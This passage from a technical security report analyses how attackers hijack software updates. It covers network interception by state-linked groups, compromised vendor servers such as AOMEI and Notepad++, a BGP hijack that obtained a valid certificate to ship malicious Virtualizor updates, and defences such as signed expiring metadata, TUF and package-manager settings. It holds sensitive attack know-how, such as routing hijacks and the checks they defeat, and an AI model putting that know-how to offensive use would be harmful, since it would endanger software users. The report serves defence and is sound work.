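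ESET observed the anycast addresses in the range to which NSPX30 sends stolen data. The transfers ESET knows succeeded were downloads from Baidu's website. For those, it relies on the more general point that part of Baidu's network is abroad. The argument is still good, but a record of the route from one of the infected computers would have made it stronger.

"Close to the victims" is also ambiguous, because the interceptor could be on the victim's router or at the local internet provider. ESET suspects a network implant on a vulnerable router or gateway, partly because Evasive Panda and TheWizards have similar abilities and researchers had found router implants that they attributed to BlackTech and another group, Camaro Dragon. The number of countries supports this, since reaching a handful of people in China, Japan and Britain through their providers would have required Blackwood to break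 into at least three companies, which is much more work than hacking a few routers.

Kaspersky likewise could not determine whether the false answers for dictionary.com came from internet providers or from the victims' own routers or firewalls. The answers varied with the victim's location and provider, which could mean the providers were the source. But hacked routers with different settings would produce the same pattern if each victim used a different provider, and Kaspersky doesn't say how many victims it saw. Two unrelated victims with the same provider receiving the same false answer would be better evidence, because a shared cause at the provider would then be the simpler explanation.

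### Hacked, cooperating or compelled

Calling a provider compromised implies that somebody broke in. A provider can also give an intelligence service access willingly or because the law requires it, and a single employee can do so without the company's knowledge. The victim sees the same forged update in every case.

The distinction between a hacked provider and a cooperating one matters most inside China, where LuoYu's recent targets include the offices of foreign organisations. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support and assist the state's intelligence work, so a group working for the government may not need to hack a Chinese provider. The state could demand access under this law, but there is no public evidence that China Telecom or any other provider gave access to one of these groups, or that the groups broke in.

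Outside China, a break-in is more plausible than cooperation, because a provider in Japan or India has little reason to help the attackers. The provider in the 2023 incident helped Volexity end the attack, which a company that had knowingly let the attackers in would probably not have done. An employee acting alone could still have let them in.

When a customer reports interception, a hacked provider will usually want to remove the intruder, unlike a provider acting under orders. A customer who suspects that the provider is acting under orders should therefore assume that the interception will continue and rely on protection that does not depend on the provider.

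### AOMEI's altered configuration files

A vendor may blame the network for a compromise that was its own fault. In May 2026 the software company ManageEngine noticed AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program, installing a remote-control tool at two of its customers. Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026) explain in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that the attackers had used the channel through which the program fetches promotional pop-ups.

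Backupper regularly downloads a configuration file over HTTPS. The file contains the address and MD5 digest of an archive, which Backupper then downloads and unpacks. A second configuration file causes another part of the program to open a page from that archive. In this case, the page opened in a one-by-one-pixel window and started the malware. Backupper did not verify where either configuration file came from. The digest was in the same file as the download address, so it gave no more protection than the one in the QQ updater. AOMEI should sign both files and have Backupper reject any without a valid signature.

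ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June and says AOMEI first replied that someone must be intercepting the update and changing it in transit. AOMEI did not address this account when reporters asked, according to *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026). It did confirm that attackers had repeatedly altered files on its update servers between April and July. The attackers did this at least twice more after the June warning.

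AOMEI had looked for the cause in June but did not find it. According to Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), the attackers changed the files for only five to ten minutes at a time and then restored the genuine versions. If a file is altered for ten minutes in a day, someone who downloads it once at a random moment that day has about a 0.7 per cent chance of getting the altered copy. AOMEI found traces of the intrusion only after ManageEngine told it the exact time of an attack in July, which let its staff check the server's logs for that time.

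Two facts gave reason to doubt interception from the start. The first two victims were in different countries and shared no infrastructure or administrators, yet both were affected in the same way within the same short period. The configuration files also travelled over HTTPS, so an interceptor could have altered them only if Backupper failed to check the server's certificate properly.

The case also weakens one argument for interception elsewhere. When Kaspersky downloaded the PPTV file that had delivered WinDealer, it received a harmless version. An interceptor who targets only certain victims could explain this, but so could attackers who alter a server for a few minutes at a time, since a clean download doesn't show that the server was clean earlier. The argument that LuoYu intercepted traffic therefore has to rest on WinDealer's random addresses.

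Nobody has identified the AOMEI attackers. Their malware stopped if the computer appeared to be in China, possibly to avoid the Chinese police or to mislead investigators. ManageEngine did not verify that the attackers had lost access to AOMEI, and nobody else has independently confirmed it. Organisations that used Backupper between April and July should check their computers for infection, because repairing the server does not remove malware already on them.

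### Redirection at Notepad++'s hosting provider

In the Notepad++ case, the attackers broke into a server at Hostinger, the company that hosted the Notepad++ website. Hostinger is a hosting provider, which rents out the servers that websites run on, rather than an internet provider, which connects customers to the network. The attackers were therefore at the vendor's end of the connection.

Notepad++'s maintainer, Don Ho, said the attackers began hijacking update traffic in June 2025 and redirected only certain users (The Hacker News, 2026). Hostinger (2026) found in its logs that the attackers had searched specifically for the Notepad++ domain, and saw no sign that they had targeted other customers on the same server. They lost access to the server on 2 September, when Hostinger updated its system software during scheduled maintenance. But they still had credentials for one of the server's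 internal services, and until 2 December they could have used them to redirect requests for the page that tells the updater where to find a new version.

Independent records fit this account. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes malicious updates in late July and early August, then a pause until mid-September. The attackers had already lost the server when they resumed, yet Kaspersky saw new malicious updates until the end of October, so the attackers very probably used the stolen credentials. Kaspersky counted about a dozen targeted machines, belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam.

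AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* explains how such a small number is possible. An attacker who controls the update server can send the forged manifest only to chosen IP addresses and the genuine one to everyone else. To an outside observer, this looks like the selective interception that ESET and Kaspersky attribute to Chinese groups. The American security company Rapid7 attributed the Notepad++ attack, with medium confidence, to Lotus Blossom, a group linked to China.

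### Telling interception from a compromised vendor

Suppose that Notewright, the imaginary note-taking program, has installed malware on an office laptop, and the vendor insists that its servers are clean. Some observations would help to decide who is right:

| Observation | More likely explanation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The update domain led to an address the vendor doesn't use | Interception | Someone may have changed the domain's own DNS records |
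| Malware came from the genuine address over plain HTTP | Either | None |
| A forged manifest arrived over HTTPS, and the updater checked the certificate | Compromise at the vendor | Attackers may have obtained a false certificate |
| Updates from several unrelated vendors brought malware to one office | Interception | Attackers may already have controlled the computers |
| Customers in unrelated networks received the same malware within minutes | Compromise at the vendor | An interceptor may have been working on several networks at once |
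| The vendor's log shows no update request at that time | Interception | An intruder may have deleted the entry |

The vendor's logs are usually the best evidence if the victim can give an exact time, as ManageEngine did. If a false DNS answer sent the laptop elsewhere, its request never reached Notewright's server and won't appear in the log. In a man-on-the-side attack, the request reached the server, and the log shows a genuine reply, which the laptop discarded. If the server itself sent the forged manifest, the log may show a reply of the wrong size. Vendors should copy these logs to another machine as they are written, because an intruder can edit them on the server.

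One way to test whether an update is being changed in transit is to stay on the office network and request the same file from the same server over HTTP and then over HTTPS. Both requests come from the same IP address, so if only the HTTP reply is forged, someone is probably changing the traffic on the way. A popular but weaker test is to connect the laptop through a phone or a VPN and see whether the malicious update disappears. This also changes the laptop's IP address, so the update could disappear either because the traffic no longer passes through a compromised office network or provider, or because an intruder on the vendor's server is choosing victims by address.

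Investigators can also roughly locate an interceptor. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. An investigator can set the counter so that a DNS query for a targeted domain gets no further than the office router. If a false answer still comes back, a device in the office sent it. If false answers begin only when the query can reach the third router, the search can start there. The test works only while the attackers are active and interested in the victim's address, so it helps to investigate before disconnecting the victim.

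### Belarus, Türkiye and Egypt

Other governments' operations provide better evidence that an attacker can deliver malware from a provider's network, although none of them involves a China-aligned group.

MoustachedBouncer has spied on foreign embassies in Belarus since at least 2014, and ESET considers it very likely aligned with Belarusian interests. Since 2020 the group has intercepted the request a computer sends to check for a network login page, and redirected the computer to the group's own server, which delivers spyware. In *MoustachedBouncer*, Faou (2023) considered whether the interception happened on hacked routers or at the internet providers, and placed it at the providers. ESET believes the group uses a "lawful interception system", the kind of equipment that Microsoft suspects a Russian group of using in Moscow.

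Citizen Lab's *BAD TRAFFIC* (2018) has more direct evidence from Türkiye. By scanning the internet, the researchers found devices on Türk Telekom's network that inspect and alter passing traffic. When hundreds of users in Türkiye and Syria tried to download certain legitimate Windows programs, the devices sent them to spyware instead. According to The Register's *Citizen Lab says Sandvine network gear aids government spyware* (2018), the programs' official websites directed visitors to unencrypted downloads by default, even if they supported HTTPS. The website owners could have prevented the redirection by offering the downloads only over HTTPS.

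In Egypt, the researchers found similar devices at a boundary of Telecom Egypt's network. According to the university's Munk School, someone used them several times to redirect unencrypted web connections on a massive scale to advertisements and to scripts that mined cryptocurrency in the visitor's browser. The researchers found that details of the forged packets matched the behaviour of PacketLogic, a commercial product from Sandvine. Sandvine called the report "false, misleading, and wrong" and demanded that Citizen Lab return the second-hand device it had used, The Hacker News (2018) reported. Sandvine's objection does not refute the redirections, which the researchers had observed.

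Citizen Lab could do this research in Türkiye and Egypt because the devices there reacted to a wide range of traffic. Attackers who respond only to traffic from a few chosen customers are much harder to detect from outside.

In all three countries, the provider or the state apparently knew the equipment was in the network. These cases are therefore evidence that a cooperating provider can deliver malware reliably. They are weaker evidence that foreign hackers could break into a provider and do the same. The 2023 incident is still the main example of foreign hackers doing so.

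### Salt Typhoon and the American carriers

A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon broke into several American telephone and internet carriers, and the intrusions became public in 2024. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said the attackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The attackers had also copied information about surveillance ordered by American courts. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published an advisory on activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, in which the intruders changed router settings and copied passing traffic. Neither document describes forged software updates.

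The intrusions do show that Chinese hackers can get into large carriers outside China and stay there. Someone who can reconfigure a carrier's routers already has much of the access needed to hijack updates. But copying traffic is easier than sending forged replies. It is also safer, because a faulty reply may break a customer's connection and lead an engineer to the intruder. A group already collecting call records might not want to take that risk.

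It is not publicly known whether Salt Typhoon ever used its access this way. The link could also be missed, because a carrier's investigators look at routers and accounts, while the forged update would be on a customer's laptop, where nobody may connect it with the carrier. In April 2023, the security company Symantec reported that Evasive Panda had targeted a telecommunications organisation in Africa. ESET mentioned the report as relevant background, but it doesn't show that the group hijacked updates there, since call records alone would make such a company an attractive target.

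### What security companies can see from their customers' computers

Security software on a laptop records which program downloaded a file and from what address, but not which device along the route sent the reply. ESET can therefore identify the malware and the hijacked program with confidence, but can't tell where on the network the attackers were.

The victims a security company finds also depend on who its customers are. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, so the absence of Americans among the Notepad++ victims Kaspersky counted is weak evidence that none were attacked. ESET and Kaspersky cannot search a provider's equipment unless the provider asks them to, and a provider that asks is more likely to be a victim than a willing participant. Confirmed cases will therefore tend to involve hacked providers, even if cooperation with the attackers is common.

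There are several reports, but they are not fully independent. ESET drew on its experience with Evasive Panda and TheWizards when it suggested that Blackwood used a network implant at its victims. Volexity presented its case as confirmation of ESET's theory, and Kaspersky based its two scenarios partly on earlier research. Volexity's case is the most important, but nobody else can check it because Volexity has not named the provider or the victims.

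The last column of the table rates the evidence for where the attackers were on the network. The group's identity is often more certain than their location.

| Case | Position claimed | Direct evidence | Reported by | Confidence in the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive Panda, 2020–2021 | Vendor's servers, a router or a provider | QQ programs downloaded MgBot from genuine addresses | ESET | Low; interception somewhat more likely |
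| Evasive Panda, 2023 | Internet provider | False DNS answers stopped when the provider restarted or disconnected equipment | Volexity | High, although nobody identified the device |
| Evasive Panda, 2022–2024 | Providers or victims' routers | Victims' computers received false addresses for dictionary.com | Kaspersky | High for interception, low for either position |
| Blackwood | Router or gateway near the victim | NSPX30 received its backdoor through requests to Baidu in Japan and Britain | ESET | Moderate for "near the victim", low for a router |
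| LuoYu | Provider or backbone | WinDealer sends data to random China Telecom addresses | Kaspersky, ESET | High for interception, moderate for a provider |
| PlushDaemon | Victim's router | Researchers have the router implant and recorded a hijacked update | ESET | Moderate to high; no report of the implant on a victim's router |
| TheWizards | Computer on the local network | Researchers have the interception tool and a forged manifest | ESET | High |
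| AOMEI, 2026 | Vendor's update servers | Server logs and file comparisons revealed the intrusion | Santharam and colleagues, Google | High; the vendor confirmed it |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Vendor's hosting provider | The host's logs show a search for the Notepad++ domain | Hostinger | High |
| MoustachedBouncer, since 2020 | Internet providers in Belarus | Login-page checks led to the attackers' server | ESET | Moderate to high |
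| Türkiye and Egypt, 2018 | Devices in the providers' networks | Scans found the devices, and forged packets matched a commercial product | Citizen Lab | High; the manufacturer disputes the report |

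## What encryption and digital signatures stop, and how each can fail

HTTPS with a proper certificate check would have stopped every forged update described so far that came from the network path. EdgeStepper, Spellbinder and the false DNS answers of 2023 all sent the updater to a server that wasn't the vendor's. That server could not have proved it held the key for the vendor's domain, so the updater would have ended the connection. Blackwood's forged replies seemed to come from genuine addresses, but they would have failed too, because the interceptor would not have had the keys agreed between the updater and the real server. An interceptor can still block an HTTPS connection, which leaves the computer without updates but does not infect it.

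HTTPS does not protect against an intruder on the vendor's own server, as happened with AOMEI. It also fails if the program skips the certificate check. Developers sometimes turn the check off for testing and forget to turn it back on, or leave it off because a company's traffic-inspection device caused errors. Other programs fall back to HTTP when HTTPS fails, and an interceptor can cause that failure. An updater should have the HTTPS address built in and treat any certificate error as a failed update.

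Even a program that checks certificates properly depends on the computer's list of trusted certificate authorities and on those authorities issuing certificates only to domains' rightful owners. Attackers have recently bypassed both safeguards.

### A false root certificate in Moscow

A computer stores a root certificate for each authority it trusts, and it accepts any website certificate that leads back to one of those root certificates. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that Secret Blizzard, a Russian group that the American government links to the FSB security service, had added its own root certificates to computers at foreign embassies in Moscow. Microsoft dates the campaign to at least 2024.

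The attackers, working at the level of the internet provider, answered the unencrypted request that Windows sends to check whether the computer is online, and Windows opened a browser window on their page. Microsoft thinks the page showed a certificate error to persuade the user to download a program. The program posed as a Kaspersky installer and contained malware called ApolloShadow. If the user gave it administrator rights, it installed root certificates and changed the settings of Firefox, which keeps its own list of trusted certificates.

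After that, the attackers could make a certificate for any website, and the computer would accept it, as would any updater that used the computer's list of trusted certificates. An updater that also checked a signature with its own built-in key would have refused a forged update, though malware with administrator rights can alter the updater.

Unlike the hijacked updates, this attack needed the user to act. People should never install a certificate or program offered on a network's login page, and administrators can prevent ordinary users from adding root certificates. Microsoft advised organisations in Moscow to send all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or to use a provider outside local control, such as a satellite service.

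### The Virtualizor hijack

In August 2026, attackers obtained a genuine certificate for domains belonging to the software vendor Softaculous and used it to deliver malware as an update to Virtualizor. Hosting companies use Virtualizor to run many customers' virtual servers on one machine. Softaculous rents servers from the German company Hetzner.

The attackers used a Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) hijack. Networks use BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and the protocol historically relied on trust. When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block. Hetzner announced a block of 65,536 addresses. The attackers announced 256 of those, including the ones for Softaculous' update server and customer site, and every network that accepted the new route preferred it.

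This timeline combines Virtualizor's *Security Incident*, the vendor's own statement, with two analyses of public routing data, Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, and Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August, 20:57 | The false route appears |
| 28 August, 21:30 | A certificate for 26 Softaculous names appears in a public log |
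| 29 August, about 08:50 | Hetzner announces the same 256 addresses itself, and the diversion almost stops within minutes |
| 29 August, after 14:00 | Hetzner withdraws its announcement |
| 29 August, 19:55 | The false route returns |
| 30 August, about 05:50 | Hetzner announces the addresses again, and the false route disappears |

The hijack therefore lasted almost 33 hours, with a break of about 11 hours. Hetzner withdrew its countermeasure while the false route was inactive, which in hindsight was too early.

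Virtualizor estimated the false route's reach using 368 observation points around the world that report which routes they follow. At its widest, the route reached about 72 per cent of them, but it kept disappearing and returning, and the average over the 33 hours was about 28 per cent. A server received the malware only if it checked for updates while its traffic was going to the attackers.

The malicious update gave the attackers lasting control of the machine that ran the customers' virtual servers. Virtualizor says it reached "a handful of servers" but cannot list them because the update requests went to the attackers' server and never appeared in Virtualizor's logs. One hosting company, AlbaHost, found the changes on 5 of its 34 machines, according to Ipregistry. Virtualizor advises every operator to look for a service named java-jre-update, reset all Virtualizor API keys, and check for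 unknown accounts and login keys.

The hijack also diverted visitors to the customer site. The vendor advises anyone who logged in there during the hijack to change their password, and anyone who entered card details to check their statements, although it says outside payment companies process the cards. Cimpanu (2026), in *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates*, says it is unclear whether the attackers tried to collect payment data.

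Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, and nothing connects them to the China-aligned groups. The false route came through NexonHost, a Romanian hosting company. Madory thinks either someone compromised NexonHost or one of its customers exploited gaps in its security.

### How the attackers got the certificate

Virtualizor's updater used HTTPS, according to Ipregistry, so the attackers needed a certificate as well as a way to divert the traffic. They got the certificate from Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues certificates free and automatically.

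A certificate authority has to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. As Google explains, it typically gives the applicant a random value to put in a specific place, such as a DNS record, and then checks for it there. The applicant can also put the value in a file on the website. The authority then looks up the site's address and fetches the file, often over plain HTTP because the site may not have a certificate yet. This check is therefore exposed to the same route hijacking that HTTPS is supposed to protect against. During the hijack, Let's Encrypt's request went to the attackers' server, which returned the right value.

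Researchers had known about this weakness for years. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018) describes how a Princeton team obtained false certificates from each of the five largest authorities. In February 2022, thieves used a BGP hijack to steal about $1.9 million from users of the South Korean cryptocurrency service KLAYswap, according to the Internet Society's *KlaySwap*. They too obtained a valid certificate during the hijack, Madory notes.

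The remedy is to run the check from several places, because a false route often reaches only part of the internet. Let's Encrypt has done this since 2020. In 2024 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to require it of every authority. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* phased it in:

- From 15 March 2025, an authority had to repeat its check from at least two remote locations but could issue the certificate even if they disagreed.
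- From 15 September 2025, it had to refuse if too many locations disagreed. With two to five remote locations, one may disagree.
- The minimum rose to three remote locations in March 2026 and four in June, and rises to five on 15 December 2026. Locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart.

Suppose a false route reaches 20 per cent of the internet, and that each location independently has a 20 per cent chance of following it. An attacker then has a one in five chance of fooling an authority that checks from one place. Let's Encrypt used one main and four remote locations, so an attacker had to fool the main one and at least three of the others:

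0.2 × (0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8) ≈ 0.005

That is about one chance in 200. With a reach of 72 per cent, the same formula gives a 49 per cent chance. The rules don't limit the number of attempts, and at least one of five would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Real locations are not independent, but a false route this widespread will probably reach enough of them eventually.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) says the rule is meant to make "equally-specific" attacks harder. In these, the attacker announces a block of addresses the same size as the owner's, and some networks follow the real route while others follow the false one. Virtualizor's attackers announced a smaller block, which had no competing route, so the rule was never meant to stop a hijack like theirs.

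| Check | Result in the Virtualizor case |
|---|---|
| Filter at the network that accepted NexonHost's route | Absent or bypassed |
| Route origin validation by other networks | Passed |
| Let's Encrypt's check from several locations | Passed |
| Certificate check by Virtualizor's updater | Passed |
| Signature on the update package | The updater had no such check |

Route origin validation checks a route against a signed record in which the owner of a block of addresses states which network may announce it and how small the announced pieces may be. Hetzner's record allowed pieces as small as 256 addresses. The attackers listed Hetzner's network number as the route's origin, as if Hetzner had announced the route and NexonHost had only passed it on, so the route matched the record.

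Ipregistry found that by 3 September Hetzner had changed the record to allow only the full block. Madory argues that a strict record would have limited the spread of the false route so much that Let's Encrypt's checks from different locations would have given different results. That seems likely, although the attackers could still have announced the full block and received part of the traffic.

A forged path is harder to stop because origin validation checks only the origin of a route. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reports that from July to October 2026, hijackers kept the real Chinese carriers as the origin of their routes and forged only the next network in the path. The remedy, ASPA, is a signed list of the networks that a network buys its connections from. A list from Hetzner would have exposed NexonHost as an impostor to any network that checked it.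 Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted lists from only 4,136 networks on 16 November.

A vendor can also use a CAA record in the DNS to limit which authorities may issue certificates for its domain, and can restrict issuance to its own account at an authority. Every authority must respect the account restriction from 15 March 2027, and Let's Encrypt already does. Such a record would have stopped Virtualizor's attackers if they could not falsify it, for example because the vendor's DNS servers were outside the hijacked address block.

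### Signed updates and old releases

A signature check would have stopped the malicious Virtualizor update, because the false certificate did not give the attackers the vendor's signing key. According to Ipregistry, signing was still only planned in early September.

The vendor's public key normally arrives with the first installation, so that first download has to be genuine. A careful user downloads the installer over HTTPS and compares its signature or digest with a value obtained elsewhere. On Windows, an updater can instead rely on a code-signing certificate, in which an authority confirms the publisher's name. The updater then has to check that name, because attackers can sign malware with someone else's certificate.

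The vendor should keep the private key off the update server, or an intruder there could sign malware. To replace the key pair, the vendor can deliver the new public key in an update signed with the old private key.

The signature also has to cover the manifest, as Citizen Lab's attack using an old QQ Browser installer showed. But an updater will keep accepting a signed manifest unless the manifest contains something that shows it is out of date. An attacker can otherwise harm the user by resending an old manifest, which is called a replay attack.

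Suppose version 4.1 of Notewright, the imaginary note-taking program, has a flaw that lets a malicious document take over the computer, and version 4.2 fixes it. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends the old signed manifest for 4.1 to a laptop that already has 4.2. If the updater installs 4.1, the laptop is vulnerable again. The updater can prevent this by recording the highest version it has accepted and rejecting anything lower.

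In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps the laptop on version 4.1 by repeatedly sending it the signed manifest that lists 4.1 as the newest version, so the updater never finds 4.2. Remembering the last version number does not help, because the number has not gone down. The vendor has to put an expiry date in the manifest and sign a new one regularly. If each manifest is valid for seven days, the attacker can hide a new version for at most seven days before the updater detects that the manifest has expired.

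An expiry date on the manifest lets the updater warn the user that something is wrong, though an attacker can still block the connection. The updater needs the correct time to check that date, and many computers get the time through an unencrypted protocol, so an interceptor can send them a false one. An updater can reduce this risk by rejecting any time earlier than the signing date of the last manifest it received.

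### The Update Framework

*A Look in the Mirror* (2008), by Justin Cappos and three colleagues, made these attacks widely known. The researchers studied ten package managers, the programs that install software on Linux and similar systems, and found weaknesses in all of them. These programs often download from mirrors, which are volunteer-run copies of the official server. Someone who runs a mirror can replay and freeze updates without intercepting traffic. The researchers invented a company, rented a server and got it accepted as an official mirror for five Linux distributions. Thousands of computers contacted it, including government and military computers.

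Cappos and others then designed The Update Framework (TUF), which they described in 2010. It assumes that attackers will eventually steal a key and tries to limit what they can do with it. TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | What a thief with only this key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all the roles | Replace the other keys, unless TUF requires several root signatures |
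| Targets | The size and digest of each file | Describe malware as genuine, but not publish that description |
| Snapshot | The current version of the targets list | Prepare a false combination of old lists, but not publish it |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hide new versions for a while |

A TUF client checks an update in this order:

1. It looks for a new root list and accepts it only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones have signed it.
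2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks its signature, its expiry date, and that its version is not lower than before.
3. It fetches the snapshot that the timestamp file names, then the targets list that the snapshot names, and checks each one in the same way.
4. It downloads the update and compares its size and digest with the targets list.

The digest is useful here because it comes from a signed list. Knowing the size also lets the client stop an endless download, another attack described in the 2008 paper.

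The timestamp key has to be on a server because it signs new files often, perhaps every day. The root keys can stay offline, divided among several people. This protection means extra work for the vendor, and if the vendor loses too many root keys, users have to reinstall the program. For a small project, a signed manifest with a version number and an expiry date gives much of the benefit.

Amazon uses TUF to update Bottlerocket, its operating system for servers, and Google uses it for the Fuchsia operating system. A version called Uptane protects software updates for cars. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, distributes its own trusted keys through TUF.

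### DNSSEC, encrypted DNS and public logs

The DNSSEC signatures that IMDA recommends would have stopped the false DNS answers of 2023 only if the vendors had signed their domains and the victims' computers had checked the signatures themselves. Few computers do this. Usually the resolver checks the signatures and sends the result to the computer in an unprotected reply. In 2023 the attackers controlled equipment between the customers and outside resolvers such as Google's, so they could have replaced the reply after the resolver had checked it. Encrypted DNS protects the reply on its way to the computer, so it and DNSSEC work best together. But encrypted DNS is not available everywhere. Russia has started blocking both main kinds, according to a headline listed in Cimpanu's *BGP hijack delivers malicious Virtualizor updates* (2026).

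An attacker on the path can also leave the DNS answer alone and forge the reply to the update request, as Blackwood apparently did. In the Virtualizor case, the DNS answers could all have been correct, because the attackers took over the address itself. DNSSEC is worth having, but it does not replace HTTPS or signed updates.

IMDA also suggests that DNS servers keep answers for a shorter time, so that fewer queries lead to a wrong address. This helps after a single false answer, but it makes the computer send queries more often, which gives more chances to an attacker who can forge every answer.

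Since 15 March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check DNSSEC signatures when they confirm that an applicant controls a domain. A vendor that signs its DNS records can therefore stop an attacker from using a false DNS answer to trick an authority into issuing a certificate for the vendor's domain.

Encryption can fail if attackers control the registry that runs a country's domain names, because they can obtain certificates for sites they don't own. In September 2026 attackers took over the registries for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and changed DNS records. They obtained at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube names, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). Checking the records from several locations would not have helped, because every location would have received the same changed records.

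Those certificates were discovered in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public lists of the certificates that authorities issue. Chrome's rules required authorities to log every certificate by 15 June 2026, according to Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*. Anyone can search the logs, and a domain's owner can get an alert when a new certificate for the domain appears.

The logs reveal a false certificate but do not stop anyone from using it. After the 12 certificates appeared in the logs, the authorities took between 34 hours and more than six days to revoke them. The false certificate for Virtualizor was in a log more than 11 hours before Hetzner's first countermeasure, so an alert could have warned the vendor early. Many updaters check neither the logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. These updaters accept a false certificate until it expires, which can take up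 to 200 days under current rules. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Attackers could obtain a certificate during a short BGP hijack, then use it for months from a hacked router or a provider, where HTTPS would otherwise have stopped them. The Virtualizor case did not involve this risk.

### Three attackers against four designs

The table compares four ways to deliver an update. In the first, the manifest and its digest arrive over HTTP. The second uses HTTPS alone. The third adds a signature on the installer but not on the manifest. The fourth also signs the manifest, which includes a version number and an expiry date, as in TUF. The table assumes that the updater does its checks correctly, that the computer is clean at the start, and that the attacker has no signing key.

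| Attacker's position | HTTP with a digest | HTTPS | HTTPS with a signed file | Signed, expiring metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | Malware runs, because the attacker writes both the manifest and the digest | Blocked, because the attacker has no valid certificate | Blocked for the same reason | Blocked; the attacker can hide updates only until the manifest expires |
| Customer's internet provider | Malware runs, and the attacker can choose the customers | Blocked, unless the user installs a false root certificate or an authority issues a false certificate | New malware fails the signature check; with a false certificate, the attacker can send an old, flawed release | Blocked; the updater refuses old releases and notices the delay |
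| BGP hijack of the vendor | Malware runs on any computer whose traffic the hijack diverts | Malware can run, because the attacker can obtain a valid certificate, as in the Virtualizor case | New malware fails the signature check; the attacker can send an old, flawed release | Blocked; the updater refuses old releases and notices the delay |

HTTPS gives the least protection against a BGP hijacker, who is often the farthest from the victim. An attacker on a home router can fool only the computers behind it, but one who hijacks the vendor's addresses can also fool the certificate authority.

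Signed metadata with an expiry date still protects updates sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS is worth adding because it hides which version of the program the computer has.

### Four questions about a download channel

The same questions apply to a text editor, a code package or a large data file:

1. **Is the server authenticated?** The download address should begin with https, and the program should stop if the certificate is wrong. It is also worth checking where redirects lead, since an HTTPS page can send the program to an HTTP download.
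2. **Who vouches for the content?** If the answer is only "the server", anyone who controls the server or obtains a false certificate can change the file. A signature from the publisher is better, provided that the key came from somewhere else. A digest helps if the user got it earlier or from a separate, trustworthy source.
3. **Does the program check this by default?** Some publishers sign their files but leave the checking to the user, and most users never do it. One way to find out is to change a byte in a test copy and see whether the program refuses it.
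4. **Which common setting turns the check off?** Many download tools have an option to ignore certificate errors or accept unsigned files. People often copy it from a forum to get past an error message, and it then stays in a script for years. If a company's inspection device causes the error, the administrator should add the company's own root certificate to the program's trusted list and leave the check on.

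## Package managers, containers and install scripts used by AI developers

A developer setting up a new machine for AI work may install several hundred pieces of other people's code in an afternoon. Most of it comes through package managers, which fetch each package and everything it depends on. None of the reports on the China-aligned groups describes a hijacked package install, but the groups' tools could be used for one. DKnife, for example, replaces any unencrypted installer or archive that its operators have listed. A developer's computer is also a good target because it often holds the keys to cloud servers, training data and unreleased models.

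With default settings, an interceptor at an internet provider cannot forge a download on any of the main channels without a false certificate. apt, the package manager of Debian and Ubuntu Linux, checks signatures, so it rejects forged packages even over an unencrypted connection. Most of the others rely on HTTPS alone, so an attacker with a false certificate, like the one in the Virtualizor hijack, could forge their downloads. Any interceptor could forge a download if someone has turned off a check, or uses a plain HTTP address for a channel that relies on HTTPS.

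| Channel | Default protection | Against an interceptor at the provider | Common setting that removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| apt | Signed index, required since apt 1.1 (2015) | Closed, even over HTTP | Marking a repository as trusted |
| NVIDIA's CUDA repositories, through apt | HTTPS and a signed index (guide for CUDA 13.3) | HTTPS alone for the first key, then closed | Fetching the key over HTTP |
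| pip, from PyPI | HTTPS with certificate checks since pip 1.3 (2013) | HTTPS alone | Marking a host as trusted |
| uv, from PyPI | HTTPS, plus digests once a lock file exists | HTTPS alone for the first download | Allowing an insecure host |
| conda | HTTPS | HTTPS alone | Turning certificate checks off |
| npm | HTTPS, plus digests once a lock file exists | HTTPS alone for the first download | Turning certificate checks off |
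| Container registries | HTTPS | HTTPS alone, unless the user names the image by digest | Listing a registry as insecure |
| GitHub releases | HTTPS | HTTPS alone | Telling the download program to ignore certificate errors |
| Install scripts piped into a shell | HTTPS, if the address begins with https | HTTPS alone; open over HTTP | Leaving "https" out of the address |

### How apt rejects a forged package sent over HTTP

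Debian's package addresses often begin with http because its package security "is designed not to need a secure network", according to the Debian Wiki. Ubuntu's main servers had begun to offer HTTPS by December 2024, but a default installation usually fetches packages from a mirror in the user's country, and outside organisations run some of these mirrors. One participant in a discussion logged by Ubuntu (2024) thought a default installation was unlikely to use HTTPS, because the change probably did not cover the mirrors. A list from the hosting company Veeble still gives plain HTTP addresses for Ubuntu 26.04.

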